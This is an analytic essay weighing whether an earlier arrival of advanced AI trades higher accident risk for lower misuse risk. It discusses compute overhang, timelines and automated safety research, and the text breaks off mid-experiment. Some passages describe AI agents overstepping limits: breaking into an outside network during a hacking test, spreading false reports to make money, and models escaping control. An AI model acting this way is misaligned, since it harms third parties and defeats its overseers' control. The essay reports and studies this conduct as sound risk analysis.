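# Whether earlier arrival of advanced AI lowers misuse risk and raises accident risk

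## The claim, and what accident and misuse mean

In the debate about AI risk, "advanced AI" means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive. Researchers call the time remaining until then the "timeline", so a short timeline means an early arrival. Most people who worry about the risks would prefer a long timeline, because it would leave more time to work on alignment, the problem of making these systems do what their makers and users intend.

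A less common view is that earlier arrival of advanced AI raises the risk of accidents but lowers the risk of misuse. Safety researchers would have had less time to work, so serious accidental harm looks more likely. Malicious people would also have had less time to get hold of capable systems and learn what to do with them, so deliberate harm looks less likely. Anyone who accepts both claims has to estimate how large each effect is, and whether the arrival date actually causes it, before concluding that later is safer.

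### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of a view that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos early in 2023. A reader wrote up the interview for the forum LessWrong as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman described a two-by-two table of timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speeds, meaning how fast AI progresses from the first systems that greatly speed up AI research to systems far beyond human experts. He thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations, and it was also the one he expected.

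One person who commented on the transcript would have understood Altman calling an early arrival better, since many people want the benefits of AI for themselves and their families as soon as possible, but could only guess at why he called it safer. Altman gave his reasons in an essay that February. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought a short timeline would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would probably make takeoff slower because there would be less spare computing power. A slower takeoff would leave time to solve the safety problem by experiment. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, another LessWrong thread, quotes and criticises the passage. One reader in the thread suspected Altman of rationalising what he wanted to do anyway, but remembered being swayed by the point about coordination when someone raised it a few years earlier.

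None of these reasons involves misuse, as Altman did not argue that an early arrival would keep AI out of the wrong hands. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay in question, does name misuse, drastic accidents and disruption of society as the serious risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company uses that term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

The LessWrong post that took up his view, *Are short timelines actually bad?*, didn't either. Its author had noticed that nearly everyone they talked to about AI risk thought short timelines were bad, but hardly anyone had seriously discussed whether they were. The post gives four reasons for speeding up: to get ahead of a race with China, to smooth out takeoff, to keep companies that respect safety in the lead, and to let those companies set an example. None of them involves malicious users. The post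 also argues against speeding up, because research results build on earlier ones and so take years to accumulate, and because the young field of technical safety research, then growing by an estimated 28 per cent a year, needed more time to grow. The author would have slowed progress at that moment, was unsure about halting it for five years, and would probably not have gone back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI.

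The claim that earlier arrival lowers misuse risk comes from a comment under the post. The commenter wrote that shorter timelines mean "increased accident risk from not having solved technical problem yet, decreased misuse risk", and slower takeoffs, but gave no argument for the part about misuse. They estimated that most of the risk came from the unsolved technical problem and from competitive pressure to release unsafe models, so they evidently gave the misuse claim little weight. They tentatively concluded, contrary to Altman, that a long timeline with a fast takeoff would be safest.

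Later writers have developed Altman's half of the argument more than the commenter's. For example, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the case for that combination without endorsing it. The paper's reason for doing so is that OpenAI's strategy assumes this combination, so the world may get it whether or not it is the safest.

In 2026, a writer with a background in computer security restated the trade-off on LessWrong in terms of two rates: the failure rate, at which new ways of going wrong appear as AI systems become more capable, and the fix rate, at which people find and repair them. While failures come faster than fixes, faults pile up, and the main worry is accidental misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. Once fixes keep pace, that worry recedes. But while researchers used the extra months to catch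 up, adversaries used them to practise, and adversaries become the main threat.

Suppose the transition from present systems to advanced AI produces 60 new kinds of fault however long it takes, and researchers can repair 5 a month. If the transition takes six months, 10 faults appear each month and 30 remain at the end. If it takes twelve, 5 appear each month and researchers just keep up. If it takes twenty-four, they have capacity to spare. The three durations are the scenarios in the 2026 restatement, but the 60 and the 5 are invented for illustration. In general, if the transition produces F faults and researchers repair r of them a month, F − rT faults remain after T months, or none once rT reaches F.

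The formula favours a long timeline because it assumes that faults increase with capability, while repairs accumulate over time. If faults also accumulated over time, say because each month more people put the same systems to more uses, waiting would help less, and past some point it might not help at all. The restatement has no data on either rate, and its author called it intuition rather than a formal forecast. The author added that strong evidence that failures do not multiply as capability grows would be a reason to reconsider.

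### The argument in five premises

Neither the 2023 comment nor the 2026 restatement states every premise the conclusion needs. The accident half requires two premises and the misuse half requires three.

A1: The more safety work people have done by the time advanced AI arrives, the lower the risk of an accident when it does.

A2: Safety work needs calendar time. More money, staff or computing power cannot fully make up for fewer years.

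M1: The risk of misuse grows with the number of malicious actors who have capable systems, and with their skill in using them.

M2: That number and that skill both grow with time.

M3: The arrival of advanced AI ends the danger of misuse, or at least shrinks it.

The accident half is simpler. If safety work lowers the risk (A1) and nobody can speed it up beyond a certain point (A2), then an arrival two years earlier removes about two years of that work. Either premise could be false without the other. Perhaps alignment is so easy, or so hopeless, that the amount of work hardly affects the outcome. Then A1 fails, and the date makes no difference to accidents. Or perhaps most of the useful work has to wait until there are powerful systems to study. Then A1 holds but a good part of A2 does not, because the years before those systems exist are much less useful than the years after.

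The misuse half of the claim depends on M3 more than it seems to. M1 and M2 amount to the observation that capable AI gets more dangerous each year as more of the wrong people learn to use it. Alone, that is a reason to wish capable AI did not exist, not to want more of it sooner. Early arrival helps only if something about it ends the period of danger, for instance because advanced AI makes defences against engineered diseases or computer attacks much stronger than the attacks. That period, "the misuse window", runs from the first systems that give serious help to malicious actors until advanced AI arrives.

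Suppose that 10 malicious groups can use such systems in the first year of the window, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, and that all the groups are equally dangerous. A three-year window then contains 70 group-years of danger, and a two-year window contains 30. Closing the window a year sooner removes the worst year, which accounts for more than half of the total. This is the strongest case for the misuse half of the claim. Without M3, however, the 40 groups are still there in the third year, and now they have advanced AI.

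M2 also depends on when the window opens. The number of malicious actors with capable systems starts growing when such systems first exist, and whatever brings advanced AI forward by a year may well bring that date forward by a year too. The window would then open and close a year earlier but last just as long, and the misuse half of the claim would predict no benefit. The claim therefore requires the end of the window to move earlier by more than its beginning does, which is an assumption about how AI development speeds up, not about malicious actors.

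All five premises concern the direction of an effect, not its size, so a person can accept all of them and still want a long timeline, as the LessWrong commenter did.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People had long divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described both categories and what they leave out. The paper describes accident risks as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways. The typical example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risks arise when people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as forging video for political ends or converting a drone into a flying bomb.

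Both categories concern the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look further back, at risks they called structural. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one well-known reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a First World War that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create a similar risk by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state with purely defensive aims might feel that it had to strike first in a crisis, and war could follow even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

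They also suggested telling the three apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change for the harm to become much less likely. For misuse, it is a malicious person, whose motives or access one might change, and for an accident, it is an engineer, who might have been more patient, competent or careful. A risk is structural when changing any one person's behaviour would barely affect it. They compared this to an avalanche, where it is often more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

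Few real cases pass the test cleanly. In early 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe relate that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The crash was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but its causes were largely structural. It also exposes a weakness in A1. More years of research on braking would not have saved the victim, because the car already had a brake that could have prevented the crash and the people in charge had reasons not to use it. A1 is plausible for safety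 work that developers apply, but a longer timeline does not guarantee that they will apply it.

The trade-off between early and late arrival needs slightly tighter definitions than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. "Unethical" use includes much that no malicious actor is responsible for, whereas M1 and M2 concern only malicious actors, so the definitions here use intention to harm to separate misuse from accidents. An accident is serious harm from an AI system that nobody responsible for the system intended, and losing control of the system altogether counts as one. Misuse is serious harm that a person or group intends and uses AI to bring about. Structural risk is harm that comes from the situation AI creates, such as a race between companies or states, with no single faulty system or malicious user behind it. Structural risk overlaps with the other two categories, as *Clarifications about structural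 risk from AI* points out, and the Uber crash is a fair example of the overlap.

Not everyone thinks the distinction between accident and misuse is worth keeping. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger objected to using the word "accident" for existential risks ("x-risks", or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He argued that the word suggests something unforeseeable, when the risk is painfully obvious and developers have failed to take it seriously. He added that good intentions don't excuse this failure and that a known side effect is not an accident. Seb Farquhar read him as saying that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, comes from negligent but unintended events, which fall between the two categories.

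Several people who replied to Krueger understood the word "accident" differently. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes similarly noted that the report of the commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Another reader added that in aviation, "accident" means roughly an unplanned and undesired loss and implies nothing about fault. They seem to be right about the word, but their objection doesn't address Krueger's second worry, that people who think of a risk as an accident will conclude that developers should be more careful and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

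He also questioned Rob Bensinger, who had defended the distinction as one between bad outcomes that developers intended and bad outcomes that they did not. He asked whether "intended" means that developers sought the outcome or only that they foresaw it. If foreseeing is enough, a company that releases a system it knows to be unsafe has committed misuse, which puts the leading developers alongside the malicious actors of M1. If the company must have sought the harm, the same release is an accident, however culpable. The trade-off makes sense only if "intended" means sought. Misuse is expected to be lower on a short timeline because ill-intentioned outsiders have less time to catch up. That doesn't apply to a reckless company already in front, which may be more reckless on a short timeline if it has less time for testing.

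### Four cases at the border

A user might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software without step-by-step instructions, to make as much money as possible by the end of the week, and not care to know how. If the agent spreads false reports about a bank and thousands of savers lose their money, that is an accident because the user never sought it, although "unethical use" would also describe it well enough. Altman seems to have had something similar in mind in the interview with Loizos, when he said he worried about "accidental misuse" in the short term. He began to describe someone getting hold of a very powerful system, then broke off to insist that AI does not wake up and decide to be evil, and did not explain what that person does with the system.

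This case counts as an accident by definition, but over time the risk behaves much as misuse does. The number of reckless users grows as access spreads, as the number of malicious users does under M2, and the longer the world waits for advanced AI, the longer they have to do damage. More time would also allow better alignment, which would help because a well-made agent would have asked what the user was willing to let it do. More time therefore has two opposite effects on accidents of this kind, and A1 and A2 cover only one of them.

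A stolen model is harder to classify, because both the developer and the thief played a part and perhaps only one of them meant any harm. A comment under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* describes a case in which someone steals a model that OpenAI trained and runs it recklessly, with catastrophic results. OpenAI might see this as misuse, since it followed from a crime against the company, but the catastrophe happens only because the model is misaligned. Under Bensinger's rule for mixed cases, if a person tries to become dictator with the help of an AI system and cannot control it, the disaster counts as an accident, because the person's intentions have no bearing on what happens. So although the theft is deliberate, the harm that follows is misuse if the thief causes it on purpose and an accident if the model escapes the thief's control.

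A short timeline makes theft of an advanced AI less likely, because fewer thieves are capable of it. But it also means that any AI they do steal is less well aligned, and they are unlikely to be more careful with it than the company that built it. Anyone who classifies the case as misuse from the start will overlook this second effect.

The third case is tampering. A small state or a religious movement might secretly alter a model that governments rely on for advice, so that it favours treaties that suit the group. If serious harm results and the group intended it, this is misuse. To the developer and the governments it looks like an accident, because nobody they know of intended the model's behaviour, and detecting it would take much the same tools as detecting a model that had gone wrong by itself. More time gives the group a better chance of succeeding and researchers a better chance of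 finding the alteration.

The argument fits M3 especially poorly. According to the misuse half of the claim, the danger ends, or begins to end, when advanced AI arrives. But if the faction has tampered with the advanced AI itself, or with a system that helped build it, the faction benefits from that tampering once the advanced AI arrives. An early date lowers this risk only to the extent that it leaves the faction too little time to learn how to tamper with AI systems. It doesn't hinder a group that already has the skill or has an insider.

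The last case involves no malicious person. Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can attack computer systems. The agents are meant to stay inside the test, but without being told to, they break into an uninvolved company's network to get a better score.

If people did this, it would be a crime and clearly misuse. But nobody at the developer wanted it to happen, so it is an accident. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test it is an ordinary accident, because a single company could presumably have prevented it by isolating its agents better. Krueger would no doubt ask whether a developer that sets agents to practise computer attacks can call the result an accident. It can in the sense that matters here, though it may still deserve the blame.

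The case also bears on A1, which concerns the risk at the moment when advanced AI arrives. This accident happened earlier, while developers were preparing and testing the systems that lead up to it. If such accidents happen often, they accumulate over a long wait much as misuse does, so added years would not be purely a gain for accident risk. The incident can also be counted as evidence for different conclusions. An analyst who classifies AI-driven break-ins by what happened to the victim will count it as evidence that attackers are getting more out of AI, which supports M1, while one who classifies them by intent will count it as evidence that developers cannot control their own agents. The victim may have no way to know which it was until somebody traces the attack back to the test.

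## What it can mean for AI to arrive sooner

A claim that earlier arrival of advanced AI raises or lowers a risk can mean two things. It can be a causal claim about what would happen if the date were brought forward, for instance by spending more on computer chips, and nothing else changed. It can also be a claim about what else is probably true of a world in which advanced AI happens to come early. The second claim can be true when the first is false. For example, hospital patients who go home after a day are healthier on average than patients who stay for a month, but a hospital would not make its patients healthier by sending them all home after a day.

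### Timelines and takeoff speed

Altman thinks a short timeline causes a slower takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects nearly the reverse association between the two. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

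On the fast view, AI systems that do AI research produce vastly superhuman successors within months, which take at most months more to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop gets going only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making the chips, and the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect no takeoff at all. All these views start from the same date in 2028, so people can agree on the timeline and still expect very different futures.

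Cotra fixed the date only to make the comparison easier, but she notes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect to wait longer for the automation of science. This is presumably because if AI gives research only a small boost after 2028, it also gives research only a small boost before then. This doesn't contradict Altman, because worlds with short timelines may tend to have fast takeoffs even if bringing the date forward in any one of those worlds would slow its takeoff.

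Early arrival can be associated with higher misuse risk without causing it. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2029 because the method turns out to be simple and cheap. Other groups can then probably copy it quickly, which makes misuse more likely than if the method had been difficult. The early date is then evidence of higher misuse risk, even though delaying the method might raise that risk further. The association matters for forecasting, but only the causal effect gives a company or a government a reason to hurry or to wait. The 2023 commenter drew an arrow from shorter timelines to lower misuse risk, and so probably meant the causal claim.

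### Which years disappear

If advanced AI arrives three years sooner, the effect on misuse depends on which three years are removed from the timeline. The dates in the following example are invented.

Suppose that, as things stand, AI systems will first give serious help to malicious actors in year 4, and advanced AI will arrive in year 10. The misuse window then lasts six years. Four changes to this timeline show that the arrival date alone determines little.

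| Change | Window opens | Advanced AI | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 years |
| All progress comes three years earlier | Year 1 | Year 7 | 6 years |
| Only the last stretch is three years shorter | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 years |
| Developers pause for two years just before advanced AI | Year 4 | Year 12 | 8 years |
| Only the first dangerous systems come three years earlier | Year 1 | Year 10 | 9 years |

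Advanced AI arrives three years sooner, in year 7, whether all progress comes earlier or only the last stretch gets shorter. Malicious actors have as much time as before if all progress comes earlier, but half as much if only the last stretch gets shorter. If the number of dangerous groups starts at 10 and doubles each year, as in the earlier illustration, a three-year window contains 70 group-years of danger, a six-year window contains 630, and an eight-year window contains 2,550.

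Moving the whole timeline earlier might still lower misuse risk a little. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper every year regardless of AI, a group that wants to make a biological weapon is worse equipped in year 1 than in year 4, but so are hospitals and network defenders. Apart from such trends, earlier arrival can lower misuse risk only if someone shortens the last stretch of development.

Unfortunately, safety work may also be worth most during the last stretch, because researchers then have capable systems to study. Suppose a year of safety work is worth one unit before that stretch and two units during it. The baseline then provides 16 units, with four from the four early years and twelve from the six later ones. Moving everything three years earlier leaves 13 units, while shortening the last stretch by three years leaves 10. Only shortening the last stretch reduces misuse, but it loses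 twice as much safety work. If late years were worth no more than early ones, both changes would lose three units, and shortening the last stretch would look much better.

Anyone who estimates the trade-off therefore has to use the same change in the timeline for both misuse risk and accident risk. It would be a mistake to compare the small loss of safety work from moving the whole timeline earlier with the large fall in misuse from shortening the end of it.

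If the last stretch before advanced AI gets shorter, the most likely cause is AI systems that do AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. This is OpenAI's own measure, and three times the output may not mean three times the progress. Any resulting speedup would come near the end of the timeline. The same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

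OpenAI had already raised the possibility of a late slowdown. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow as it nears recursive self-improvement, when AI systems can improve their own successors. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI also said it expected that it and other developers would need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. Such a slowdown should reduce the risk of accidents, but it lengthens the misuse window and would not by itself stop malicious people from using systems they already have.

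Altman's argument for early arrival conflicts with the argument from misuse. He wanted an early start and a slow takeoff, but slower progress in the last stretch before advanced AI arrives gives malicious actors more time, so the misuse argument favors a shorter stretch. Part of a takeoff may come after advanced AI has arrived, and the two arguments conflict only over the part before.

"Sooner" can also apply to some abilities and not others. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, collects arguments for bringing forward the abilities that would let AI take over safety research. If developers could do this without speeding up anything else, safety work would improve while the misuse window stayed the same length. It is doubtful that they could, because a system that can plan and run alignment experiments can probably plan and run other experiments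 too.

### Compute overhang

"Compute overhang", the spare computing power in Altman's argument, is existing computing power that developers could turn to AI at once. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, defines overhang slightly more broadly in *Cruxes for overhang*, as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially by using more computing power for training. A developer that could immediately train with a hundred times as much computing power as it does now has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

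The argument starts from the fact that models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and that chips get cheaper whether or not anyone uses them for AI. Suppose companies neglect AI for ten years and then discover how well it works. They can immediately buy far more computing power than the same money would have bought ten years earlier, so their models improve suddenly. If they instead spend heavily from the beginning, their models improve sooner, but before long they are using about as much computing power as they can afford. After that, they can add more only as fast as factories produce chips and investors provide money. Because some of the progress happens earlier, advanced AI arrives sooner, but the last stretch of development takes longer.

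People usually bring up overhang as an objection to pausing AI development. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power as before. If researchers also learned to use that computing power 64 times as efficiently, a billion-dollar training run would effectively be 4,096 times larger.

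The first of these figures looks much too high. A factor of 64 in three years means that prices halve every six months. Chip prices more typically halve about every two years, which gives a factor of about 2.8 over three years. The efficiency gain also depends on what the pause covers. The commenter assumed that governments would limit only the largest training runs, so companies and hobbyists could keep improving smaller models.

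Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for technologies that had jumped ahead after a delay and found none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. That is a fair reason not to treat Heninger's result as decisive, but the worry that AI would jump ahead after a pause still has no known precedent.

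How much developers would catch up after a pause depends on how progress works. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. Progress may follow an underlying curve, so that developers who stop for two years soon return to where they would have been, or it may resume at its old pace, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. The group expects the truth to lie somewhere in between, though a full recovery is unlikely because developers learn from each training run. A run that uses 10^28 operations will go better if the same developer completed one with 10^27 a year before. A pause also interrupts the growth in revenue, investment and staff that comes with each success. A leap happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A policy that makes computing power more expensive, or slows the spread of research ideas, creates no overhang of this kind.

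*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs, because they give developers less time to see what an AI is doing and correct it. The essay therefore opposes a pause to the extent that it makes sudden jumps in AI capabilities more likely. A commenter there said a pause would probably delay powerful AI but shorten the "crunch time", the critical period just before it arrives.

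Using the dates above, suppose developers start a two-year pause in year 2 and make up one of those years during the last stretch. The misuse window then opens in year 6 and closes in year 11, so it lasts five years, one less than if nobody had paused. A pause long before advanced AI can therefore shorten the window, although a pause just before advanced AI lengthens it.

### Was there anything left to use up?

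Some of Altman's readers pointed out in 2023 that companies could still multiply their spending on training many times, so a large overhang would remain even if advanced AI arrived within a few years. Hurrying would not have avoided it. Others thought Altman meant the gap between the computing power that advanced AI needs and the amount that exists when somebody builds it. On that reading, waiting would widen the gap, because ten more years of better chips and methods might allow advanced AI to run on a small cluster.

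Both points can be true, because the effect on the overhang depends on what makes advanced AI arrive sooner. Spending more on training uses up an overhang. Discovering a better training method enlarges it, since every existing chip can now do more. Building more chip factories adds to the stock of chips that could be used with a later discovery.

Altman later sought vast sums to build chip factories, and *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised him for abandoning his own reasoning. His defenders replied that if new chips go straight into AI development, no idle stock builds up, and developers can notice problems as their systems grow. Progress would then be faster without necessarily jumping suddenly. But a sudden jump could still happen if somebody found a much better way to use the chips already built.

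Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, entirely reject the argument for hurrying. They call it "a pretty bad argument" in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, and describe its premise as the hope that the smartest AIs would always take up a sizable fraction of the world's computing power, so that no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once.

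The premise does look weak for models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to a commenter on AI Impacts' post, OpenAI probably trained it on about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, but running it takes only about 8. The training hardware could therefore run about 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. The commenter added that a model three times the size takes about nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. By that rule, the larger model would need 90,000 processors to train and 24 to run, so its training hardware could run 3,750 copies. Heavy spending on training therefore uses up one kind of overhang but enlarges another, the number of copies that can run once training ends.

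By 2026, developers were far less able to scale up just by choosing to. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, predicts in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the growth in computing power that has driven AI progress since 2020 will probably slow soon. Investors could in theory pay for several more orders of magnitude of computing power, but that would take hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns. They are more likely to invest in steps, checking what each round of products earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, which slows growth further.

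If Epoch AI is right, early spending is affecting the growth of computing power roughly as Altman predicted. Takeoff could still be fast, because the data centres companies have built can run very large numbers of AI researchers once such systems are good enough, and better methods would get more out of the same machines. The overhang in training has probably shrunk since 2023, while the overhang in running finished models has grown. Only the first of these changes slows takeoff, so the case for spending quickly to slow it looks weaker than it did when Altman made it.

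### The case for GPT-3 in 2010

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argued against hurrying AI development to avoid overhangs. It was responding mainly to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had defended training models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano had argued that avoiding this method would make people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate removing an overhang from discovering new capabilities, and that each discovery brings danger closer.

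Conjecture also argued that small advances compound, using a graph in which a slight early gain brought catastrophe forward by a large amount. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* showed that this does not follow from exponential growth. If capability grows as C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and a discovery moves the world to where it would otherwise have been a year later, capability becomes C₀e^(k(t+1)). The absolute gain in capability compounds, but every later milestone arrives just one year earlier, however steep the curve has become. Conjecture replied that the graph was only a reminder that small actions can have large effects, which is true but doesn't support the graph.

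In a reply to a commenter, Christiano thought that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems only half a year closer, because investment, chip production and training new researchers also take time. The world would lose a year now and regain half a year later. The loss and gain would balance if later years were worth twice as much for safety as years now.

Suppose AI progress jumps ahead by one year today, which makes advanced AI arrive f years sooner, and a year of safety work done late is worth v times as much as one done now. The net effect on safety work is (1 − f)v − 1. If f is 0.5, the jump is worthwhile only if v exceeds 2. If f is 0.8, v must exceed 5. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he allowed that the average gap might be smaller.

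He concluded that the world would probably be better off if somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. AI might then have reached the capabilities of early 2023 by 2018, taking about eight years to make progress that actually took less than three. Progress would be slower by that stage because developers would already have made the easy discoveries and begun larger training runs. People would have had more time to respond to the danger, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

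Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that it was harmful in 2023, though less so than people would think if they ignored overhangs. But he said he might well decide later that faster progress in 2023 had been beneficial, if really good safety work turned out not to start until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. If catastrophically dangerous AI was very close, however, faster progress could do significant harm. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it around GPT-2, in 2019, and doubted that large language models were the inevitable route to advanced AI.

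The premise that early progress slows later progress is also uncertain. Another participant compared advances in AI and other technologies, and found no sign that a large advance slowed progress afterwards. The work was unpublished, the data were few and the analysis was not rigorous, so it hardly refutes Christiano, but it does mean his estimate of half a year rests mainly on judgement.

His argument concerns alignment, but a longer last stretch also gives malicious actors more time to practise, whatever safety researchers gain from it. Suppose that, in the example above, the first dangerous systems come a year earlier and advanced AI half a year earlier. The window then runs from year 3 to year 9.5 and lasts six and a half years instead of six.

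### Thirty years or three

How much earlier arrival matters depends on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive, and so do its effects on misuse risk and accident risk. One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion noted that getting ahead of a race with China is an important reason to hurry if advanced AI is 30 years away, but much less important if it is ten years away.

Suppose advanced AI is 30 years away and the misuse window opens in year 24. That leaves plenty of time for the whole course of progress to move earlier. If that shift brought AI one year sooner, safety researchers might lose one of their least useful years while the window stayed at six years. Early spending could also make AI arrive sooner but lengthen the window, and then misuse would increase.

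If advanced AI is three years away and malicious actors can already get serious help from AI, the window for misuse before advanced AI arrives is already open. Anything that brings the arrival forward then shortens the window by the same amount. An arrival one year sooner would remove a third of the time left for malicious actors, and for safety researchers too, at a stage when safety work may be most useful. Large new data centres may take too long to build to have much effect, which would leave faster research, including research by AI systems, as the main way to bring the arrival forward.

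## Why less time could mean more accidents

A short timeline raises accident risk only if the missing years would have produced safety work that matters (A1) and nobody can do that work in the years that remain (A2). A2 may look like the weaker premise, because companies often finish projects sooner by spending more, and safety research could in principle be sped up the same way.

### Research that has to happen in order

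Extra money speeds up a project less when each step depends on the one before. Researchers can't repair a fault until they notice it, and they can't tell whether the repair lasts until they have tried it for a while. Suppose a research programme would take one team eight years, and a quarter of the work must be done in sequence while the rest can be split among teams. With n equal teams, the programme takes 2 + 6/n years. Two teams need five years and six teams need three, but no number of teams can finish in under two. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If advanced AI arrives in 18 months, the programme will be unfinished however much anyone spends on it.

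A field's early years may contain more steps that have to happen in sequence than its later years. Some researchers studying what happens inside AI models have used models small enough to run on a laptop, but they still needed time, because each result suggested the next experiment. A lost early year may therefore be hard to make up, even if researchers would have got less done in it than in a later one.

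New researchers also take years to train. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. Someone who joined the field today would have that much experience only six months before the end of a three-year timeline.

Because the AI safety field is growing, it does more work in later years than in earlier ones. Suppose it has 100 researchers and keeps growing at 28 per cent a year, the rate estimated in early 2023. It would do about 870 researcher-years of work in five years but only about 392 in three, so cutting the timeline by two-fifths would remove more than half of the work. However, the field's growth depends partly on AI progress. Funders may have become more willing to pay for safety jobs once GPT-3 gave researchers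 something to experiment on, and university groups found that students came for problems they could work on. If all AI progress had come three years earlier, some of the field's growth would probably have come earlier too.

Institutions may learn more slowly than researchers. In an online exchange between two forecasters, the one who expected advanced AI sooner described 2035 as the other seemed to imagine it. In that scenario, cheap AI systems are reshaping the economy but still lack a few abilities that would make them a threat to humanity. They have caused some minor disasters, so politicians take the risks seriously and have probably agreed on treaties. Alignment research has had 13 more years, and the field has ten times as many outstanding researchers with at least five years' experience. Advanced AI is still at least five years away. Even for this scenario, the forecaster who described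 it would say only that the chance of a good outcome was above 50 per cent.

Some of that world's safety would come from AI having proved hard to build, rather than from its arrival date. But the extra years would have produced the treaties and the experienced researchers.

### A month with strong models

Other people think the date matters much less than how developers use the last months before advanced AI. Christiano's guess that most early safety work was worth at most a tenth as much as late work supports this view. If researchers learn more in one month with strong models than in a year without them, losing three early years would set safety work back less than losing three months at the end.

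One reason less time could mean more accidents is that some faults don't exist yet, or hardly matter, in weak models. For example, after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, admitted in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Such an exercise would have taught researchers very little in 2020, when no model could have broken into anything.

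This weakens A2, but the date still matters. The late months are valuable only if developers spend them on safety and have enough of them to notice a fault, try a repair and see whether it works. Shortening the timeline at the end leaves fewer of these months.

The late months could also be worth more because strong models can do some of the research. If they can do enough of it, safety work may take far less calendar time than it has so far, and A2 could fail altogether.

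### What automated researchers have done

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that, with little human help, reduced faults such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

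The August study by Chen and colleagues covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised requests for harmful help. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's stronger models, worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then shared the result with the other four and started again.

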